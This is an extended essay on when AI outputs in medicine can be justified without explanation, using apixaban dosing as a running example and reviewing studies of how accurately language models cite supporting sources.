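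If a hospital suspects its assistant of halving doses on age alone, staff can test this without knowing the assistant's reasons. They can change the woman's weight from 58 kg to 75 kg and see whether the recommendation rises to 5 mg, as the label requires. But a patient's record contains hundreds of details, and any of them might be the source of a shortcut. With a faithful explanation, staff would know to test the weight first.

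## Can an answer be justified if nobody knows how it was computed?

Suppose a hospital tests its AI assistant on thousands of patient records and finds that it gives the dose on the drug's label 99 times in 100, but nobody can find out how it computes its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor would then be justified in accepting its next answer. Those who say yes argue that tests, or good reasons for the answer, can justify accepting it without an explanation of how it was computed.

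### The paracetamol argument

Doctors have recommended paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues use the drug to argue that people can trust an AI system without understanding it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are justified in relying on paracetamol.
2. Nobody fully understands how it works.
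3. So people can be justified in relying on something that nobody fully understands.
4. Their justification for relying on paracetamol comes from clinical testing and from the institutions that oversee it.
5. An AI system can go through comparable testing and oversight.
6. So people can be justified in relying on an AI system that nobody fully understands.

The philosopher Alex John London draws a stronger conclusion from similar cases, warning that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients where medicine knows little about the underlying causes, because less accurate systems miss diseases and lead to unnecessary tests (quoted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

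Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but step 5 relies on strong assumptions. Every paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule, so a trial of some tablets is good evidence about the rest. An assistant makes a new claim about each patient, and its developer may replace the network, so test results carry over only if the new patients resemble those in the test and the network stays the same. People also notice when a painkiller fails, whereas a patient on too little apixaban may feel fine until she has a stroke. These differences don't defeat the argument, but they mean that the hospital has to test the assistant on patients like those it treats and test again whenever the system changes.

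Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a program isn't enough to trust it. They imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants by sensible criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less. That is true, but understanding also helps people find such flaws. Someone reading the program would spot the sports-car rule immediately, while a test on ordinary patients might miss it because few of them drive such a car.

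### What counts as reliable

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán (2025) applies this idea to AI in *Beyond transparency* and calls the result computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) had already used it to defend knowledge gained from computer simulations that are partly opaque to the people who run them.

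On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs would be true most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, even if its record so far is different. Evidence of reliability comes from three types of "reliability indicators": the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which researchers accept or reject results. Similarly, he says, scientists trust what they see through a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, because observers know what they are looking for, and because other scientists can challenge an observation.

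Durán illustrates the view with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The network scored 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95% of the time, although the score is actually the probability that the network rates a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs.

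Durán says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that somebody is a criminal on the basis of facial traits alone, however accurate their network is. This seems right, but it's hard to derive from his definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that is usually right, and this one was, its outputs look justified. He could answer that success on these photographs doesn't establish success in general, and he does doubt that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set.

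Some arithmetic supports that answer. About 40% of the photographs came from the "criminal" group. Suppose the network correctly classified 95% of each group, and the police used it in a town where 100 of the 10,000 adults, or 1%, were criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 adults, so only about 16% of those it flagged would be criminals.

Durán can also answer that reliability indicators include expert knowledge, and experts have no good reason to think a face reveals criminality. But this answer depends on whether the evidence is of a kind that could support the conclusion, not just on how many outputs are correct. That is a question about justification in the ordinary sense, so the most defensible version of reliabilism about AI already relies partly on reasons.

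### True by luck

Baum and colleagues (2022) and Schmidt and colleagues (2025) defend explanation by arguing that a belief based on an AI system's answer can be true and justified but still fall short of knowledge if nobody knows how the system reached that answer, because the belief may be unsafe. Philosophers call a belief safe if the person couldn't easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Somebody who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief, but the same method would have given a false one a minute later.

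The assistant would be like the stopped clock if it recommended 2.5 mg for the 82-year-old woman because of her age alone. A doctor who believed the recommendation would have a true belief, but the same method would have given the doctor a false one about the heavier man of the same age.

A reliabilist can reply that a method which fails on similar patients isn't reliable, and that tests can expose those failures. On this view, the doctor isn't merely lucky if the system also gets similar cases right, and knowing the cause is just one way to find out whether it does. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to test.

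Another reply applies when the doctor can check the reasons. Once she has compared the woman's diagnosis, age and weight with the label, her belief rests on those facts, and it no longer matters whether the assistant reached its answer by luck. However, many AI systems make predictions that can't be checked against anything like a drug label. If a system predicts that a patient will return to hospital within a month, a doctor can look for reasons for and against the prediction, but she can't look up the answer. She then depends much more on the system's reliability, so the objection about luck is stronger.

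### Accurate about the wrong thing

A reliability figure also depends on what the testers count as a right answer. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm that a healthcare system used to allocate resources to patients. The algorithm used predicted medical spending as a measure of medical need. It predicted spending accurately for both black and white patients, but black patients were sicker than white patients with the same spending, so it underestimated black patients' need.

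Suppose two patients will each cost $5,000 next year, although one has two chronic illnesses and the other has four. An algorithm that predicts $5,000 for both predicts their spending correctly, and more accurate spending predictions would not help the sicker patient.

Explaining exactly how the algorithm calculates spending would not be enough to reveal the problem. People need to know that it uses spending as a proxy and that equal spending hides differences in illness, and they have to decide that resources should follow illness. If the aim were to help the patients who would benefit most from treatment, and spending tracked that benefit well, the same scores might be defensible. Faults of this kind lie in the choice of target, which people can examine without knowing how the model computes its scores.

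Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that the people responsible for an algorithm should make that choice public, along with the other information that the public needs to judge whether its decisions are justified. Their example is a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. They ask for four kinds of disclosure:

- **Value:** the goal of the system and the limits on it, such as preventing an attack while treating people fairly and not disrupting matches too much.
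- **Translation:** how those aims became something measurable. The designers might count turning away an innocent fan as exactly as bad as letting in a terrorist, which a security expert would probably dispute.
- **Performance:** how well the system meets its measurable aims, and what data the testers used.
- **Consistency:** proof that the system applies the same rule to everybody. Loi and colleagues say that this is technically feasible even if nobody can read the rule.

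In the healthcare case, the translation step would have made it clear to everyone that "need" meant "expected spending". Doctors and patients would then have known what to question, although the step wouldn't have shown that this meaning was a mistake.

Loi and colleagues go further and argue that every decision the system makes is justified, including those based on wrong predictions, if the goals are worth pursuing, the translation is defensible, the performance is good enough, and the system applies its rule consistently. They take this from John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions. A bank may therefore be justified in refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, because no lender can predict repayment perfectly. If the applicant asks for an exception, the bank can reply that it would have to offer the same exception to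 everyone, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

This may justify the bank's decision, but it doesn't justify the claim that this applicant would have defaulted. It also gives him little help if the bank has made a mistake in his case. As Buijsman points out, information about a whole system lets people challenge its use but not the reasoning behind an individual decision. Retraining also causes a problem, because a new version of the model may treat the same applicant differently. Loi and colleagues say the bank should announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

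Babic and colleagues also want more than reliability. They call a system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. They argue that what matters morally about a decision is whether good reasons favour it, and that those reasons don't depend on how the machine works inside. They conclude that people can trust a system that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. To show how a system might fail to be justifiable, they imagine a queue for kidneys in which 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all come ahead of 50 healthy black patients in their twenties. It's hard to see what could justify that ranking, and people can object to it without studying the algorithm.

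### From a good system to a good decision

In high-stakes work, a person usually decides whether to accept the system's answer, so the results also depend on when that person overrules the system. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86% of the time and people working alone 55.5%. People who saw the system's answers were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

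Buijsman concludes that even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations, because they could help people see when to follow the system. He admits that the evidence for this is limited and that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions. He also accepts that if an opaque system improves the final decisions anyway, outcomes alone are no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain. He advises giving opaque systems supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. In this report's terms, he wants people to be able to justify the decision, whether or not they can explain the output that helped them reach it.

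### A second model that argues for the first

If the network can't give the doctor reasons, another program might. One proposal is to pair the opaque model with a second model that has learned the relevant subject, including its ethics, and writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument isn't meant to describe how the first model reached the recommendation.

The case for this design is strongest when a doctor and a system disagree. Suppose the doctor has chosen 5 mg for the 82-year-old woman because she overlooked the patient's weight, and the system recommends 2.5 mg. The doctor knows that the system is usually right, but she rechecks her own reasoning and finds no mistake. She needs somebody to point out the weight. A causal explanation might not do that. If the explanation were that the network had reacted to the word "frail" in a nurse's note, she would know what produced the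 answer but not why it was correct.

The obvious objection is that the second model only produces rationalisations. *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2022 panel discussion, describes an example Boris Babic used against LIME and similar methods. A judge denies parole, and a court clerk says the reason was the prisoner's orange shirt. The clerk has found something that fits the decision after the event, but it does not explain why the judge made it. A second model that writes an argument for every recommendation, good or bad, could be doing something similar.

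Defenders of the design reply that an argument can be good regardless of how it was produced. The woman's weight is a good reason for the lower dose even if the first model didn't use it, whereas the orange shirt is a bad reason for denying parole even if it swayed the judge. They add that an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert may notice.

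The first part of this reply is right, but the second is too optimistic, because an argument can mislead by leaving something out. "She is 82 and weighs 58 kg, and the label halves the dose for patients who meet two of three criteria" is true, but it leads to the wrong dose if she has a clot in her leg rather than atrial fibrillation. The doctor can find the error only by thinking of something the argument doesn't mention.

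Arguments can also be reasonable individually but inconsistent with each other. The second model might defend 2.5 mg for one patient with a single criterion by citing the risk of bleeding, and 5 mg for another such patient by citing the label. A doctor who sees only one of these patients won't notice the inconsistency, so somebody would have to compare the arguments across many patients.

Babic and colleagues raise a different objection to automating justification. They say machines are good at retrieving facts, but facts don't determine which values should come first. A machine can't settle that by working out what most people think, either, because slavery was wrong even where it had wide support. Their objection is much stronger for some questions than others. Deciding who should get a kidney means weighing need against expected benefit and fairness. But once the FDA has set the criteria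 for a dose of apixaban, arguing that a patient meets them takes only facts about the patient. Even for the kidney decision, a program could set out the considerations and leave people to weigh them.

### When the less reliable system has the better argument

The more reliable of two systems may not be the one that offers arguments for its answers. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and comes with a second model that generates arguments for B's answers. For one patient, A's answer is a 5 mg dose and B's is 2.5 mg. Should B's argument sway the doctor?

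Assume that one of the two doses is correct, that each was equally likely to be correct before the systems answered, that each system is equally accurate whichever dose is correct, and that the systems make errors independently. Before the doctor reads the argument, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{P(A \text{ right and } B \text{ wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong and } B \text{ right})}=\frac{0.99\times 0.20}{0.01\times 0.80}=\frac{0.198}{0.008}=24.75$$

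or about 25 to 1. The probability that B is right is therefore only 3.9%.

The argument changes these odds according to how much likelier it is to appear when B is right than when B is wrong. This is its likelihood ratio:

$$L=\frac{P(\text{argument}\mid B \text{ right})}{P(\text{argument}\mid B \text{ wrong})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of B after reading the argument are $L/24.75$.

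| Likelihood ratio of B's argument | Probability that B is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 28.8% |
| 24.75 | 50% |
| 100 | 80.2% |

So an argument this good has to be about 25 times more likely to appear when B is right than when B is wrong before the doctor should even be undecided. If the second model can argue equally well for a right dose and a wrong one, the ratio is 1, and the doctor learns nothing from the fact that B has a good argument.

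The conclusion depends little on the assumption that errors are independent. In the best case for B, it is right every time A is wrong, and the odds still favour A by 0.20 to 0.01, or 20 to 1. If the two systems tend to fail on the same patients, the odds in favour of A exceed 25 to 1, and if B is wrong whenever A is, B is never right when they disagree.

However, the doctor can also check the facts in the argument. If the argument relies on the patient having atrial fibrillation, being 82 and weighing 58 kg, she can look at the record and weigh the patient. If these facts are correct, the label dose is 2.5 mg, and this is one of the rare cases in which A is wrong. The evidence now comes from the record, the scales and the label, so it doesn't matter that the second model could have written an equally fluent case for 5 mg.

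The facts may also show that A's 99% is the wrong figure to use for this patient. If A were like the program that always answers "5 mg", its overall accuracy would give the doctor no reason to follow it once she knew that her patient qualified for the lower dose.

When no such check is possible, the hospital can estimate the likelihood ratio by experiment. It could take past cases with known answers, have the second model defend the right answer in some and a wrong answer in others, and count how often doctors find the argument convincing. If 90% of the arguments for right answers convinced them and 60% of those for wrong answers did, a convincing argument would have a ratio of 1.5. In the disagreement with A, that would raise the probability that B is right from 3.9% to 5.7%.

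## When does a citation support the claim it is attached to?

A doctor who can check the facts in an argument herself doesn't have to rely on the system that wrote it. Citations are supposed to make that check quick, but they can also lend authority to a claim that nobody has checked. This problem is much older than language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) found 46 studies, covering 32,000 quotations, of whether references support the claims they are cited for.

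To find out whether a citation supports a claim, a reader can check four things, roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. The source exists.
2. It is about the subject of the claim.
3. Any quotation from it is exact.
4. The passage establishes every part of the claim.

A citation can pass all four checks and still be a poor basis for a decision, for example because the source is out of date or describes different patients from those the decision concerns. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's adequacy for its intended use as a separate question. The checks also don't show that the answer came from the source, which is a question of provenance.

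### Real sources on the right subject

Invented sources have turned up in court filings and research papers, but models that search for their sources seem to invent few of them. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three open-weight models answer unsolved biomedical questions using ten search tools, then checked the 4,863 citations they produced. About 35 (0.7%) led to no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records.

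A source that exists may still have nothing to do with the claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and told them to cite sources in various formats, apparently from memory. When the models gave PubMed IDs, the serial numbers of articles in the main database of medical research, every ID belonged to a real article. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible number will match one. According to an automatic checker, though, the article failed to support the claim in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. When the models wrote ordinary references with authors and titles, only 45% to 83% of the references matched an article, but roughly half of those articles supported the claim.

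Checking that the source and the claim share a subject catches the worst of these errors. In one of Jeong's cases, a model wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but it attached the wrong citation number. The check wouldn't catch an assistant that took a dose of apixaban from a passage about knee surgery, because the passage is about the right drug.

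### Exact words and missing conditions

Software can check a quotation by searching for it in the source, without judging what it means. This helps catch invented quotations, but an exact quotation can still leave out important parts of the source.

Suppose the assistant writes that the 82-year-old woman should take 2.5 mg twice daily because she has atrial fibrillation and meets two of the label's three criteria. To support this, it quotes the label's reduced dose word for word but ends the quotation before the criteria.

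| Part of the claim | Does the quotation establish it? |
|---|---|
| The label includes a dose of 2.5 mg twice daily | Yes |
| This dose is for patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | No |
| Patients must meet at least two of three criteria | No |
| The woman is 82, weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation | No, and nothing in the label could |

The claim is true, but the quotation supports only part of it. It would equally support the same recommendation for the 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kg, which would be wrong, so a doctor who sees only the quotation can't tell the right recommendation from the wrong one.

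A longer quotation can be more misleading when it omits a condition. If an ellipsis removed a drug label's requirement that patients meet two criteria before their dose is halved, the quotation could seem to recommend half the dose for anyone aged 80 or over, even though every remaining word came from the label.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise the quality of citations with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to:

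$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims that need a source}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

If an answer makes five claims and has six citations, and the citations fully support three of the claims, its recall is 3/5, or 60%. If five of the six citations support their claims, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Definitions differ on whether a citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision.

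We need both precision and recall to describe an answer's citations. If a model makes ten claims and attaches one perfect citation, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%. If it instead attaches every document in the library to every claim, its recall may be excellent, but its precision will be terrible and nobody will be able to find the relevant passage.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports human ratings of the citations from four search engines. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, averaged 74.5% across the four engines. Those systems are out of date, but later studies of much better models have also found many claims without full support.

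### Fourteen models and four guidelines

In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models could give doctors quotations good enough to verify an answer without opening another document. The test worked like this:

1. A language model wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection it wrote a request for a fact, a patient case and a question about how to discuss the subject with a patient.
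2. Another model selected the relevant sections of the guidelines for each question, and all 14 models under test received the same sections.
3. Each model wrote an answer of two or three sentences, with instructions to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim.
4. A language model picked out the sentences that made clinical claims. Software then checked whether each had a citation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses.
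5. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs, read the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether they supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence a further search found in the sections the model had read.

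| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Has full support | Has full support after further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
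| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The bottom three models often failed to attach an exact quotation. The others nearly always attached one, but it often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and gave exact quotations for 645 of them. The judge found full support for 244 of those, partial support for 399, and no support for two. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the benefit, but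 not the starting week.

Most of the missing details were in the text that Opus 5 had read. The judge model searched the sections again for 345 partly supported claims and found a suitable passage for 316 of them, which brings the total to 85.1%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because software confirmed that each new passage was in the guideline, but no second judge confirmed that it filled the gap.

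So the 37.1% mostly reflects poor quoting rather than invented medical claims. But a doctor with two minutes to spare still has to find the passage about 12 weeks herself, and she can't tell from the quotation whether the claim is one of the few that the guideline doesn't support.

Among claims with exact quotations, the quotations fully supported 37.8% of Opus 5's claims and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. A small part of this gap arises because Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which give a quotation more to support. Just over half of its claims with quotations ran to 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long claims but kept its own rate of full support at each length, its overall rate would have risen only to about 45%.

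Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues first asked for a "short" quotation. When they asked instead for one that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The table's figure for Opus 5 with the original instructions is from its worst run. Two repeats reached 43.4% and 43.2%, so the new wording probably raised its share by about 13 points rather than 17.

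All these results come from favourable conditions, because the four guidelines contained the answer to every question. An assistant that searches the web has to find the evidence first.

### Reports from the open web

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested deep research agents built on 14 models. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then paired each sentence with its sources and tried to open every link. One LLM judge decided whether the cited page was about the same subject as the sentence, and another decided whether the page supported the facts in the sentence.

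For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant. The share of pages that supported the claims ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between relevance and support was clearest for GPT-5.4. Almost 100% of its links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% supported the claims. Three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

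The factual scores may be too low because the judge of factual support may have seen only the start of each page. The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters (about 800 words), and Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the judge of factual support had the same limit. If it did, it would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in the page, because the rules gave no credit for absent or uncertain evidence. This would have lowered scores most for citations to long documents, such as clinical guidelines.

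The other reason is the way the software assigned citations. When a passage ended with one citation, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, even if the model had meant it only for the last sentence. Zhang and colleagues applied a citation only to the nearest claim before it. This choice matters a lot for models that put their citations at the end. Under Zhang's rule, 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation, but 86.3% would have had one if each citation had covered up to five claims.

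Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

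The average fall was 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 lost 62 points while Opus 4.6 lost 22. The share of links that worked and the share of cited pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but the models may also have written more detailed sentences after searching more, and such sentences are harder to support.

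A limit of 5,000 characters couldn't easily explain the whole decline, because it would have applied at every depth, although it could contribute if longer searches led to longer documents. The starting point is also uncertain. A score of 78.6% would result from 11 supported citations out of 14, so the figures for two calls may rest on very few citations. In the main results, each model probably answered fewer than the study's 130 questions, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't come from 130 attempts. I would put more weight on the gap between relevant pages and supported facts, which appeared for every model, than on the exact slope of the decline.

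### Different ways to count failures

Jeong's study gives a lower failure rate, but it counts a citation as a failure only if it doesn't support the claim at all. Of the 4,649 real citations that its judge assessed, 15.9% failed by that standard. Another 46.7% supported the claim only partly, and 37.4% supported it fully. Someone who needs evidence for every part of a claim would therefore count almost 63% as failures.

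The failure rate, 15.9% overall, also differed between models. It was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, which produced most of the citations, 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations in the sample. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed support in the body of a paper. However, the failure rate was 16.1% in a smaller check of 149 citations against the full text, so relying on abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the result much.

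*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automatic system that writes medical questions, collects models' answers and checks whether the cited sources support each statement. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, half or more of the answers lacked full support. Full support is a demanding standard because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a model would fully support only 48% ($0.9^7$) of its seven-statement answers.

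### How far LLM judges agree with people

All the recent results depend on language models to judge support. In the 2024 preprint of SourceCheckup, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because two graders who both say "supported" most of the time will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

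$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two people graded 70 claims from Zhang and colleagues' study without seeing the judge's verdicts. One of them agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70, so $p_o$ is 0.914. Chance would have produced agreement on about 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.86. Kappa was 0.81 between the other person and the judge, and 0.85 between the two people. By this measure the judge did about as well as a person, although both graders co-wrote the paper.

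In the few disagreements, the judge was always stricter than the person. Both people accepted all 30 claims the judge marked as fully supported, but of the 30 it marked as partly supported, one person found full support for four and the other for five. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5, the model's true rate of full support would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37%. Other judges gave different rates but a similar overall pattern. Among claims with exact quotations, Grok 4.3 found full support for 29.6% of Opus 5's and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's.

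Agreement was much worse in Jeong's study. One LLM judge found that 15.9% of real citations gave no support, and the other found 10.6%. A human reader without medical expertise assessed 50 citations, with a kappa of only 0.29 with the first judge and 0.51 with the second. The reader rejected 6 citations, while the judges rejected 18 and 11. Jeong suggests that either the judges were too strict or the reader mistook papers on the right subject for papers that supported the claim. Only experts could settle which explanation is right, and none have graded the sample yet.

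The sample partly explains the low agreement, because Jeong deliberately filled it with citations that a judge had rejected or that the two judges disagreed about. The task was also harder, because Jeong's judges had to decide what a whole abstract implied about a claim, while Zhang's judge compared one sentence with a short quotation. If the harder task explains some of the difference in agreement, then exact quotations, even incomplete ones, make citations easier to check because a grader can see what is missing.

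People with relevant training disagree too. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to rate how well 100 articles supported or contradicted a claim on a five-point scale, then had them discuss their differences and agree on a rating. The annotators' first ratings matched this consensus for only 54, 57 and 69 of the 100 articles. Even on a simpler scale of support, contradiction or neither, they matched it for 73, 75 and 78. We therefore can't expect an LLM judge to match any one person every time, and small differences between models' scores may reflect where a judge draws the line between full and partial support.

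### A smaller checker

Running a large model on every citation is expensive, so Jin and colleagues built Med-V1, a cheaper alternative with only 3 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini write claims from a million medical articles and used a search tool to find other articles relevant to each claim. A panel of three language models then rated how far each article supported or contradicted the claim, from −2 to +2, and gave reasons. They trained Med-V1 on 1.5 million of these ratings.

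On five sets of biomedical claims, the two versions of the checker Med-V1 were right 72.8% and 73.2% of the time. Large models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%, while the small models that Jin and colleagues had started from scored about 51%. Two reviewers examined 100 errors by each version and judged that 68 and 71 of them were either acceptable answers or the result of badly written claims. That would lower the error rate from about 27% to about 8% or 9%. However, the reviewers could see Med-V1's answers, which may have swayed them, and they didn't look for mistakes among the answers that the tests had marked as correct.

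Jin and colleagues then ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from 6,152 clinical guidelines. It rated 54.2% of them as at least partly supported and about 5% (some 2,700) as contradicted by their own source. Reviewers examined 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over that period.

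About two in three of Med-V1's warnings were false alarms. An editor could still use it to find several hundred real errors by reading 2,700 citations instead of 57,000. The audit doesn't show how many errors Med-V1 missed, because nobody reviewed a sample of the citations it hadn't flagged as contradictions.

A hospital would have to test Med-V1 on drug labels before using it to check an assistant's citations, because the model was trained on titles and abstracts. The hospital would also need a stricter threshold. Jin and colleagues counted partial agreement as support, so a quotation that gives the reduced dose of apixaban without the two-of-three rule could pass.

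## What does an argument need besides citations?

Suppose the assistant writes the following about the 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine:

- He is 82 (patient record).
- An age of 80 or over is one of the criteria for the reduced dose of apixaban (FDA label).
- The reduced dose is 2.5 mg twice daily (FDA label).
- The ARISTOTLE trial gave no significant evidence that the reduced dose, correctly used, did worse against warfarin than the full dose (published analysis).
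- He should therefore take 2.5 mg twice daily.

The first four statements are true, and each has a source that fully supports it, so they would score 100% for citation recall and precision. But the conclusion is wrong, because the man meets only one criterion and his label dose is 5 mg.

### The parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The table applies them to the correct advice about the 82-year-old woman.

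| Part | Purpose | In the advice about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Her label dose is 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Data | The facts of the case | She has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, is 82 and weighs 58 kg |
| Linking rule (Toulmin's "warrant") | Connects those facts to the claim | Patients with this condition who meet two of three criteria get 2.5 mg |
| Backing | Reasons to accept the rule | The FDA approved the label, and the ARISTOTLE trial used the same rule |
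| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | "Presumably", or "on the facts in the record" |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions | Unless she is bleeding, takes ketoconazole, and so on |

The argument about the man has data and some backing but no linking rule. If the assistant had to write one, the mistake would be much easier to find. It could write "patients of 80 or over get the reduced dose", which anyone with the label can see is false, or it could write the real rule, which would raise the question of what the man's second criterion is.

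Sources can supply the data, the linking rule and the backing. The exceptions are harder to cite because they concern what is absent. A patient's record rarely contains a sentence saying that she doesn't take ketoconazole. The assistant can at most name the medication list it searched and give the list's date, so that the doctor can judge whether the search was good enough.

### Putting the conclusion first

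Some professions teach people to arrange arguments so that readers can check them quickly. Lawyers learn to state a conclusion, then the rule, then how it applies to the facts, and the US military tells its writers to put the "bottom line up front". *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns these conventions into a prompt that instructs a model to answer yes or no, list two or three facts from the text, explain how each fact supports the answer, and conclude by restating the answer.

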